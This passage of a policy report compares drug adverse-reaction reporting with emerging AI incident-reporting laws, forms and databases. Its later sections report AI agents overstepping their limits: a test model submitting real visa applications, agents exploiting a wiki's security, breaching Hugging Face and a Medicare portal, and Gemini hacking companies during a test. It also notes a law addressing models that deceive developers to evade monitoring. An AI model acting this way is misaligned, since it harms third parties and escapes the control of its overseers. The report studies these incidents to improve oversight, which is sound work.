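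*Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues, 2015) has the most detailed measurements of the early stages. The study used the FDA's database from 2002 to 2009 and covered six drugs, each paired with one reaction. Three of the reactions were on the label when the drug went on sale. The other three were unknown at launch, and the FDA warned about them later.

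For each pair, Hashiguchi and colleagues measured the time from the start of the patient's reaction to the FDA's receipt of the report. They then recalculated three statistics every three months after launch, including the proportional reporting ratio and the information component, to see when each first passed its threshold. They repeated the calculations as if every slow report had arrived 15 days after the reaction began. The ranges in the table cover all three statistics.

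| Drug and reaction | On the label at launch? | Median days from reaction to report | Months from launch to signal | Months to signal if reports took 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (for cholesterol), muscle breakdown | Yes | 113 | 5–10 | Under 1 |
| Aripiprazole (an antipsychotic), neuroleptic malignant syndrome | Yes | 99 | 2–7 | 2–4 |
| Teriparatide (for osteoporosis), high blood calcium | Yes | 125.5 | 5–9 | 2–7 |
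| Telithromycin (an antibiotic), severe liver injury | No | 327.5 | 18–23 | 9–11 |
| Varenicline (for giving up smoking), suicidal behaviour | No | 173 | 19–24 | 7–12 |
| Exenatide (for diabetes), pancreatitis | No | 238 | 33–44 | 0–5 |

For the unknown reactions, the median lags are from the period before the FDA issued its warnings. The company's 15-day deadline is about 5% of the median lag for telithromycin and 9% for varenicline, so it covers a small part of the time between an injury and the regulator hearing of it.

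The law cannot explain why reports of unknown reactions took longer, because it requires companies to send those reports sooner. During a drug's first three years, American companies can save reports of reactions on the label for a quarterly filing, which might account for much of the 99 to 125.5 days. Reports of unlisted reactions fall under the 15-day rule but still took 173 to 327.5 days, presumably because doctors were slow to connect the illness with a drug whose label didn't mention it.

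The shorter lags after the FDA's warnings support this explanation. The median fell to 16 days for telithromycin, 57 for varenicline and 87 for exenatide. Part of the fall may be an artifact, since the data stop at a fixed date and miss slow reports of recent reactions. But that alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 327.5 days to 16.

The dates of the signals cast doubt on how much the statistics contributed. The FDA first warned about exenatide and pancreatitis in October 2007, but none of the three statistics passed its threshold until 2008. For varenicline, the FDA's first warning came in November 2007, two of the statistics passed their thresholds in the same quarter, and 121 of the 123 reports arrived in that quarter or later. So the publicity probably produced much of the statistical signal, and the FDA must have had other reasons for concern. Telithromycin was the only drug for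 which a statistic crossed its threshold in the quarter before the FDA's warning, and by then the database held at most six of the eventual 28 reports.

The recalculation in the last column is best read as the most that faster reporting could achieve. For exenatide it moves the signal from almost three years or more after launch to the first five months. But it counts the 15 days from the start of the reaction, not from the day the company heard of it, so the patient, the doctor and the company would together have had about two weeks to report it. Many doctors probably reported pancreatitis only because the FDA had told them about it, and the recalculation assumes they would have suspected the drug years earlier. Hashiguchi and colleagues also seem to have moved only the reports of the six pairs to earlier dates and left the rest of the database in place, which would make the excess appear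 sooner.

The study is also limited to six drugs, which Hashiguchi and colleagues selected arbitrarily. The press had covered all six reactions heavily, so they may not represent less publicized reactions, which are the majority. The researchers left out slow-developing harms such as cancer, and including them would have lengthened the delays. The data are also at least 17 years old, and companies now send reports electronically. But faster transmission doesn't help a doctor who has not yet suspected the drug, so the gap between known and unknown reactions may well persist.

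### From the clinic to Uppsala

African studies have followed reports further, to their entry in VigiBase. *An analysis of the trends, characteristics, scope, and performance* (Masuka and Khoza, 2020) covers 4,071 reports from Zimbabwe's reporting scheme between 1993 and 2017. The median time from reaction to entry was 548 days, and the mean was 857 days. A quarter of the reports took more than 1,131 days, or about three years.

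Several features of the Zimbabwean scheme make this a poor guide to the rest of the world. About 72% of the reports came from a programme that asked clinics to look for reactions to HIV and tuberculosis drugs, and another 17% came from vaccine monitoring. Nurses wrote 68% of the reports. The national regulator verified each report and judged its cause before uploading it, and uploads depended on having enough staff. No reports went into the system in 1994, 1997 or 2002. Zimbabwe also joined the WHO programme four years after it set up its own scheme, so its earliest reports had to wait.

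The reports were slow to arrive, but their median completeness score was 0.90, far above that of VigiBase as a whole. A national centre that spends months checking a report may give reviewers better evidence but delay the warning to patients.

Uganda's delays were shorter. In *Adverse Drug Reaction Onsets in Uganda's VigiBase*, Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues (2018) found a median delay of 571 days for reactions that began in 2012 and about 11 months for those that began in 2013 and 2014. For those two later years, the median was 186 days for pharmacists' reports, 315 for doctors' and 415 for other health workers'. Serious reactions reached VigiBase no faster than mild ones, though they should arrive faster in a system with an urgent route for serious cases.

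Masuka and Khoza compare their result with a median of 73 days in France, from a study of the French national system between 1986 and 2001. That figure probably leaves out the time reports took to reach Uppsala. They also cite a global average of 2.40 years, close to Zimbabwe's mean of 2.35 years. If that average still holds, Zimbabwe's delay is typical and France's is unusually short, but the average comes from older research that predates the EU's regular transfers to Uppsala.

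### Waiting for enough cases

Even if companies sent reports instantly, a signal would take time to appear, because analysts usually want at least three reports. Suppose the arthritis drug injures the liver of 1 patient in 10,000 and gains 20,000 new patients a month, so that two of them suffer liver damage each month. If 94% of reactions go unreported, the median in the 2006 review of under-reporting, a report arrives about every eight months and the third arrives after 25 months. If 85% go unreported, the median for specific serious reactions, the third arrives after 10 months.

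When a harm is rare and a drug sells slowly, getting more reports shortens the wait more than getting them faster. Sending each report three months sooner would bring the third one forward by three months. Persuading doctors to report 12% of injuries instead of 6% would cut the wait from 25 months to about 12.

In practice, reviewers tend to wait for more than three reports. The median number of supporting reports was 15 for signals about reactions on EMA's list of serious events that medicines often cause. Across more than 10,000 published signals, a median of nine years passed between the first VigiBase report of the drug and reaction together and the year the signal was communicated.

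The nine-year figure may overstate how slow the system is, because it counts from a single report, which might have been a coincidence and which nobody could have acted on alone. It also includes old medicines whose first reports go back decades. But it may understate the delay too, because it leaves out harms that nobody has noticed yet, including those of recently launched drugs, which may take just as long to find.

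### From signal to action

UMC's *Communicating signals* notes that the signals UMC sends out usually need further evaluation, which national regulators have to do. *Signal management and risk minimization strategy*, a case study of the cancer drug obinutuzumab, explains that in the EU, one member state or a designated member of EMA's safety committee first confirms that the signal deserves attention. The committee then decides how urgent the signal is and what kind of review it needs. The company can submit more data before the committee makes its recommendation.

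EMA's *Six-year review shows success of the EU signal management system* reports that the committee made its recommendations a median of five months after a signal was confirmed, and the fastest took five days. These figures leave out the time it took to detect the signal, as well as the time companies took to change their leaflets and doctors took to read them. Over the six years, EMA and its partners reviewed more than 26,000 potential signals, and the committee assessed 453 of them, fewer than one in fifty.

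The more recent numbers, for 2024, look similar. According to a summary by Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences (NIHS), EMA reviewed 1,254 potential signals that year and the committee assessed 71. Of those 71, 32 led to changes in the product information. About three-quarters of the potential signals came from monitoring EudraVigilance.

Some of the delay comes from gathering better evidence. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) compared 101 signals that led to a label change with 71 that the committee closed without action. The odds of a change were nearly eight times as high when at least three types of evidence, such as case reports, clinical trials and animal studies, supported the signal, though with so few signals the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 40. The odds were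 about four times as high if the reaction was serious, if the drug was no more than five years old, or if there was an explanation of how the drug might cause the harm. A statistical excess of reports made no clear difference. A regulator with only a handful of case reports therefore has good reason to look for other types of evidence, but trials and laboratory studies take time. Still, case reports were the only evidence for 43% of the signals that led to a label change.

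Withdrawing a drug, the most drastic action, takes longest. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reports a median of six years between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal in any country, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. When the first report came sooner after launch, withdrawal did not follow it any faster. An early report seems to have helped little if the regulator then waited for proof.

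Once regulators had agreed on a warning, a patient's country made only a small difference to when it was issued. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compares four national agencies' communications about medicines approved between 2001 and 2010. The British and French regulators had 63 communications in common, issued a median of 12 days apart, and the British regulator was first 52 times. Twelve days is a long time for a doctor to keep prescribing a dangerous drug, but it is short compared with the months or years before the first warning.

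### One month for a vaccine

The chain can move much faster. Britain began using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine on 4 January 2021, and the EU authorised it on 29 January. Some recipients then developed blood clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, and had low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 March | Austria stops using one batch after a nurse dies and another falls ill |
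| 11 March | Denmark suspends the vaccine |
| 15 March | Germany suspends it after seven cases of clots in the brain's veins among 1.6 million people vaccinated, and France, Italy and Spain follow |
| 18 March | EMA's safety committee finds that the benefits still outweigh the risks, but that the vaccine may be linked to very rare clots |
| 7 April | The committee concludes that these clots should be listed as a very rare side effect |

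The EU reached its conclusion 31 days after Austria's decision and 68 days after it had authorised the vaccine. The illness was distinctive, which made the excess easier to detect. Ordinary clots are common, and on 11 March EMA reported only 30 cases of clotting among nearly 5 million vaccinated people, no more than it would expect without vaccination. The excess became obvious when the committee looked at the unusual kinds of clot separately. Among people under 50, it counted 12 cases of clots in the brain's veins within 14 days of vaccination, when it would have expected about 1.35.

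That comparison needed the number of people vaccinated, which VigiBase lacks. Governments were running the vaccination campaigns and counting the doses, so regulators knew roughly how many people of each age had received the vaccine. They could compare the cases with the usual rate of the illness, without having to compare reports with other reports.

The vaccination campaign also shortened the wait for reports. By 22 March EudraVigilance held 86 cases of clots in the veins of the brain or abdomen, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people who had received the vaccine. That is about 1 reported case per 290,000 people, so about 870,000 people would have to be vaccinated to produce three reports. Europe vaccinated that many people within weeks, and a popular AI model might reach them as quickly. The arthritis drug, with 20,000 new patients a month, would take more than three and a half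 years to reach the same number.

Doctors were also watching for side effects. Romanov and colleagues found that COVID-19 vaccines accounted for 39.2% of all the reports VigiBase received from 2020 to 2022. Reports multiplied once the clots were in the news. On 18 March the British regulator knew of five cases of clots in the brain's veins with low platelets. Two weeks later it knew of 44, and some of the new ones were presumably illnesses that doctors had seen earlier without suspecting the vaccine. Meanwhile, laboratories in Germany and Norway found that patients had antibodies that activate platelets, as in a known reaction to the blood thinner heparin. The signal therefore concerned a serious illness and a new product, and had a plausible mechanism. Insani and colleagues associate all three with label changes.

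The European authorities did not have to wait for Uppsala, because EMA already held the cases from the EU and Britain in its own database. They also acted before they were certain. Germany suspended vaccination after seven cases, when about one would have been normal. It could do so because other vaccines were available and a suspension was easy to reverse. It resumed vaccination within days of EMA's statement of 18 March, then limited the vaccine mainly to people aged 60 and over at the end of March. Denmark, which had the epidemic under better control, stopped using the vaccine altogether on 14 April.

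## What AI companies must report today, and to whom

A drug company that learns of a liver injury is legally required to report it in a standard format to a regulator, which passes the case on to other countries. For AI, governments have written several reporting laws since 2024, most of them narrow, but they have barely begun to develop a common report format or a way to exchange reports between countries.

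In October 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications with the US government. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it in May and August. The applications were incomplete. The department processed none of them and said its systems had stayed secure. Anthropic itself told the government about the episode, and it's hard to find a law that required it to.

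### Five reporting duties

The table covers the EU and the three American states with laws on AI incident reporting. Most of the definitions and deadlines come from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), and the newer American ones from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
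|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | National authorities | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | In force |
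| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority for the 24-hour reports | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | The state | Starts in early 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | The state | Starts in early 2027 |

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its reporting deadlines are shorter than the 15 days that drug companies get to report a serious reaction. They apply only to events that meet the law's definition of an incident, and few events have met it.

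### The European Union

Article 73 covers **high-risk systems**, the AI Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The provider must report a **serious incident**, which is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
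- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 does not require reports of near misses, such as when a hospital's AI system recommends a lethal dose and a nurse catches it. Some countries would require a drug company to report the equivalent error with a medicine.

The Commission's draft form for these reports requires fairly little at first. It covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to a final report. Like the European rules for drug trials, it allows an incomplete first report because a company that had to finish its investigation first would report late.

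Providers probably won't file under these deadlines for some time, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The duty on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, already applies to those that the Act regards as posing a "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The law requires only that their developers report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in 2025, agree to send a first report within a set number of days after learning of an incident. The limit is 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure,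 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The AI Office has had the power to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent its first formal demands for information on 29 August, some about safety and security and others about copyright and training data. If the answers fall short, it can evaluate a model itself. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, but the AI Office also handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore oversee a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would oversee a small firm's hiring tool built on the same model.

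OpenAI has sent the AI Office at least two reports, one of them about a German wiki for software developers. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four outside researchers found AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) using the site between 11 May and 2 July to store results and leave hints for later agents. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI systems, and a few tried to exploit flaws in the site's security. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. In September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but declined to say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether the company met the requirement to avoid undue delay. For medicines, EMA's system checks this every month by comparing the dates.

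The other report was about OpenAI's agents breaching Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that OpenAI may not have had to report the breach, since it caused no death or injury, didn't disrupt critical infrastructure, and arguably didn't breach fundamental rights or seriously harm property. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is also investigating Anthropic, and that the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

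Drug law has separate rules for trials, with shorter reporting deadlines. The AI Act seems to be written for products, but several of the worst known incidents with AI agents happened before the model was on sale.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 requires a report of a **critical safety incident**, and any of four events qualifies:

- Somebody gets hold of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or alters them without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
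- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

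Only the fourth can apply before any harm is done. Anthropic's visa applications don't meet the first three, because they injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. They probably wouldn't meet the fourth either, since the model seems to have been trying to finish its task, and leaving a visa form unfinished would not be catastrophic.

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach also fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research centre GovAI. Fischer and Presta write that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the definition so far.

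New York and Illinois will cut the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California. New York's legislature first passed a version that tied reports to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final law adopted California's wording, which is broader because one injury can be enough. This is an improvement on paper, but companies will still have nothing to report unless a model injures somebody or does enormous damage, or a developer catches it in a dangerous deception.

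GovAI recommends extending the laws to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants governments to try "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. American drug law already has a modest form of this protection.

### No federal duty in the United States

No federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, Lee and Hedlin wrote in an October 2026 opinion article, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law "clearly" requires such reporting.

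The White House has nevertheless told companies to report. After Anthropic's disclosure, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced in October, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the statement, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the accompanying warning: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

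"Mandate" overstates this. Lee and Hedlin point out that the force is not a regulator, and that somebody would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable measures. At its first formal meeting, the force put Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches and hacks. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. A company that ignored all this would risk the administration's anger, which may be enough to make a firm that wants government contracts comply. But a drug company that withholds a case is breaking a law with fixed, published terms.

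Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a White House accord on 29 September, promising internal controls and outside audits. Lee and Hedlin note that the accord does not require reports to regulators or set deadlines for them. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) describes a follow-up meeting in early December, where the companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They want the independent board that will check compliance to meet by 31 January 2027.

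Without a duty to report, companies have chosen when to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta give two examples. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company has since apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

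Several bills in Congress would create a federal reporting duty. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach. The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others, and the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

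As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of the largest developers, would have stopped states from adding new incident-reporting duties. According to a later summary from one of its sponsors, the bill would keep state laws that offer stronger protection. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The bill would require companies to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and registered outside evaluators to report certain grave and imminent risks within 72 hours. It would also override some state laws on incident reporting. It is a bit awkward that one of the main federal proposals comes from a company that would have to obey it, although drug companies also help to write the ICH guidelines.

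These proposals disagree on who should receive the reports. An American drug company sends its cases to the FDA, but an AI company might one day have to report to Homeland Security, Commerce, a process run from the Department of War, three state governments or some mixture of them. The Department of Commerce already has a centre that tests AI models, but Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

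### A common form with 29 questions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has produced the nearest thing to E2B. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 criteria, or items of information that a report can contain. It argues that countries should agree on a form before they set up their reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be expensive. E2B's history supports this argument, since the United States took about 13 years to move from E2B's second version to its third.

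Perset and colleagues drew 88 candidate criteria from four existing sources, including two databases of AI incidents and the OECD's portal on product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 that filled gaps. The 29 criteria fall under eight headings, from basic facts about the event to the system's training data and its degree of autonomy. Some have a fixed set of answers, which makes reports easier to compare, and others take free text.

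Only seven are compulsory. Anthropic's visa case could satisfy them like this (the entries are invented):

| Compulsory item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Model under test files real visa applications |
| Description | A practice form failed to load, and the model found and submitted the live one |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Direct cause |
| Who is submitting the report | An employee of the developer |
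| Supporting material | The company's public account |
| Severity | Hazard |
| Type of harm | Public interest |

The OECD uses "incident" for events that lead to harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a violation of rights, and "hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to harm. "Hazard" seems right for the severity entry because the department processed none of the applications, but an official who had spent a week tracing their source might call it an incident. The form accepts both, so it can record near misses that the EU's definition leaves out.

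The OECD's minimum requirements for an AI incident report make the name of the AI system optional, along with its developer, the date and the country. A drug-safety report must include a suspect medicine to count as a case, but someone can report to the OECD's minimum standard that "a chatbot" gave dangerous advice without identifying it. This makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, because a customer often can't tell which company's model is behind a shop's chatbot. But nobody could trace such a report to a product, and tracing is most of what regulators do with drug reports.

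The list also has no field for a case number. If Anthropic and the State Department both reported the visa applications, the receiver would have to work out from the text that the two reports described the same case. Perset and colleagues chose the questions and possible answers, and left each authority to build its own form and to make more of the items compulsory if it wished. They did not set out to define a message that computers exchange, as E2B does.

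The OECD intends the framework for governments and national authorities, and encourages them to test it. It also plans to build the framework into its own public monitor. However, the framework is currently one of several. The European Commission wrote separate templates for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. Sidhu and colleagues find that the high-risk template focuses on identifying the exact product by its EU database number, serial or batch number, and software version. This makes it much closer to a drug report than the OECD framework is. They also compare a third proposal, from a research centre at Georgetown University, which calls for more technical documents than the other two.

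### From one government to another

AI incident reporting does not yet have an equivalent of the WHO programme for medicines. In the last months of 2026, governments announced one channel and proposed a voluntary pilot, and some issued a joint statement with companies.

The United States and China agreed on an AI incident channel at a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), from the staff of ChinaTechNews, describes it as a direct line between the two governments. They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

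In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China AI dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said the two sides were still setting up the channel, which would let each promptly warn the other of a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) also calls the channel a plan. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that it would cover serious incidents involving each country's models. Trump and Xi met again in China that month and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included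 this agreement.

Even a finished channel between the US and China would depend on companies reporting to their governments. Lee and Hedlin argue that the leading AI companies in both countries don't currently give their governments the information that a useful warning would contain. China's government has wide powers over its technology companies, and its internet regulator has recently demanded safety tests and protection against loss of control. But several ministries and agencies share the oversight, and China has no single specialised centre for AI safety, so a warning from Washington might reach a diplomat in Beijing well before it reached anyone able to assess it.

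The Paris statement of 9 November involved more governments, and seven companies signed it, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Its supporters called for independent assessments, better incident reporting and clearer responsibilities, according to a summary of the French presidency's announcement by the Lebanese news site Libnanews (2026). The companies agreed to share information about known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. A public directory would hold non-sensitive evaluation results. The French announcement includes no timetable or sanctions. Britain intends to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

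Singapore's proposal is the closest to the WHO's pilot of 1968. On 28 October its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed to an online meeting of leaders a voluntary trial in which interested countries would exchange reports of AI failures and near misses. The countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what to record, then look for secure ways to collect and exchange the reports, and only then decide whether a larger scheme could work (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026).

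Wong wants the reports to come from governments, businesses and others who use AI, because most information on the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that build them. In drug safety, doctors do this when they report to the national centre instead of the company. Some evidence suggests that users notice things developers miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

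The WHO pilot began with American money and ten countries that already had national monitoring centres. Wong's proposal has neither so far. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, said that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion. They set no dates and did not say in their statement that anyone had accepted the proposed pilot.

### Databases built from the news

Anyone looking up AI incidents around the world today has to use public collections. These include the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor; the AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative; and the AIAAIC Repository, which also takes reports from the public. These collections get their contents differently from VigiBase, to which they are sometimes compared.

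The OECD's monitor scans news outlets that it considers reputable, based partly on their web traffic. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and editors review each one before adding it. The database encourages submissions by ranking contributors on a leaderboard. Much of what people submit is also press coverage. Its definition of an incident includes any "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. AIAAIC's definition includes only events that have become public.

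Most cases in VigiBase were never mentioned in a newspaper. The Irish woman's jaundice would reach Uppsala because her doctor made a phone call and the law required the report to be passed on. But Anthropic's visa applications could hardly have appeared in a press-based database before October, five months after the first of them, because until then outsiders had nothing to report. The same is true of Gemini's hacking of three companies. If the newspaper had not called Google, the monitor might still have no entry for the hacks.

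Publicity distorts VigiBase too. In 1999 it was distorted by false reports of autism after the MMR vaccine, but analysts could see the distortion because it stood out against thousands of ordinary reports. A database built from the news contains only incidents that an editor found interesting. It will include a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, but it may miss a benefits system that wrongly rejects one applicant in fifty, unless a journalist finds enough of those applicants. The number of entries could double in a year because AI did twice as much harm or because newspapers hired more technology reporters.

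The collections' editors also have no one to ask when they doubt a case. Uppsala's staff can go back to the national centre, which may hold the doctor's letter. An editor of the AI Incident Database can read more articles, but the company has the logs that would settle what the model did. The database hosts several classification schemes, and Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to every entry, so a search for one type of harm can miss cases.

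Researchers have used these collections to find recurring kinds of harm and gaps between the risks developers foresee and those that occur. The OECD intends to open its monitor to direct submissions, using the 29 criteria. This would bring in events that no journalist has covered, but companies would still not have to submit anything.

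## Could the same chain carry AI incident reports?

Outsiders learned of the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed because the company announced them, and of the hacking by Google's Gemini because a newspaper called. Some researchers think governments should collect reports of such events the way they collect reports of drug reactions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, endorsed "adverse event reporting" for AI. It argued that even perfectly designed safety rules cannot prevent every serious harm, and that regulators may already have the powers to deal with many of the harms that come to light. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, compared 11 American reporting systems, including the FDA's, and proposed one for AI that would start with a short list of severe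 events.

Both proposals concern reporting inside the United States. Extending them to a chain that ends in a global database takes an argument by analogy with medicines, which needs five premises:

1. People can write up each harm as one report and count it alongside similar ones.
2. Companies learn of the harms, and the law can make them report.
3. Pooled reports reveal patterns that a single country would miss.
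4. Governments forward the reports they receive.
5. A trusted body with a secure income holds the reports.

All five are roughly true of medicines. An AI chain would need all of them, because a report is of little use if nobody forwards it.

### Can anyone count AI incidents?

Each drug-safety report covers one patient who had a suspected reaction to a medicine. The table pairs the main fields of E2B, the standard format for these reports, with their closest AI equivalents.

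| E2B field | Closest AI equivalent | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | Incident number | Yes |
| Reporter and sender | A user, relative, victim or researcher, then the organisation that sends the report | Yes |
| Patient | The person harmed | Sometimes: an incident may harm a company, thousands of people or nobody |
| Suspect drug and batch number | The model and its version, the instructions a business has given it, and the tools (other programs) it can use | Partly: any of these can change overnight |
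| Other drugs | Other software involved, and other influences on the person | Partly |
| Dose and dates | Hours of use, or the access that someone gave the system | Partly: there is no common unit |
| Reason for taking the drug | The task | Yes |
| Reaction, coded in MedDRA | Harm, coded from a shared list | Partly: MedDRA covers illnesses but not stolen files |
| Effect of stopping and restarting | Whether the behaviour stops when the company withdraws a version, and recurs when it reruns the task | Partly: the same request can produce different answers |
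| Narrative | Transcripts and logs | Yes, but they are much longer and may contain secrets |

The suspect drug is one of the hardest fields to adapt for AI incident reports. An arthritis tablet has the same contents in Ireland and in Ohio, and the batch number identifies a faulty lot. An AI company can change a model without changing the product's name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the new version encouraged some users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, and that OpenAI withdrew it after about a week. If reports named only "ChatGPT", incidents involving that version would be grouped with those involving every other version. OpenAI should know which version answered at a given time, so the date and time of a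 conversation could serve as a batch number, but only the company could look up the version.

The model may also be only one part of the product. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a modest model can become a powerful agent once somebody connects it to tools and memory. If a shop's AI agent does harm, the fault may lie with the model, the shop's instructions or a tool. Drug law handles a similar uncertainty by requiring each manufacturer to presume that an unidentified product was its own. If lawmakers adapted this rule to AI, both the shop and the model's developer would report. This would create duplicates, but without the rule each could leave the reporting to the other.

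Counting victims is difficult too. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) asked how many conversations a year with American users involve a chatbot encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it. To get a minimum figure, they searched the AI Incident Database. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 they found 12, totalling between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 described individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composites, including one based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. The composites probably account for most of the total.

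Drug companies can send a case report only if they can identify a patient. Under that rule, only the six entries about individuals would qualify. The count would then rise from two to six, and both numbers would at least cover the same kind of report. But the excluded figure from OpenAI may be the best evidence of how common the problem is. A drug company would send the regulator such a finding separately from its case reports, and an AI incident-reporting system would need the same second route.

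### Two incidents in the same form

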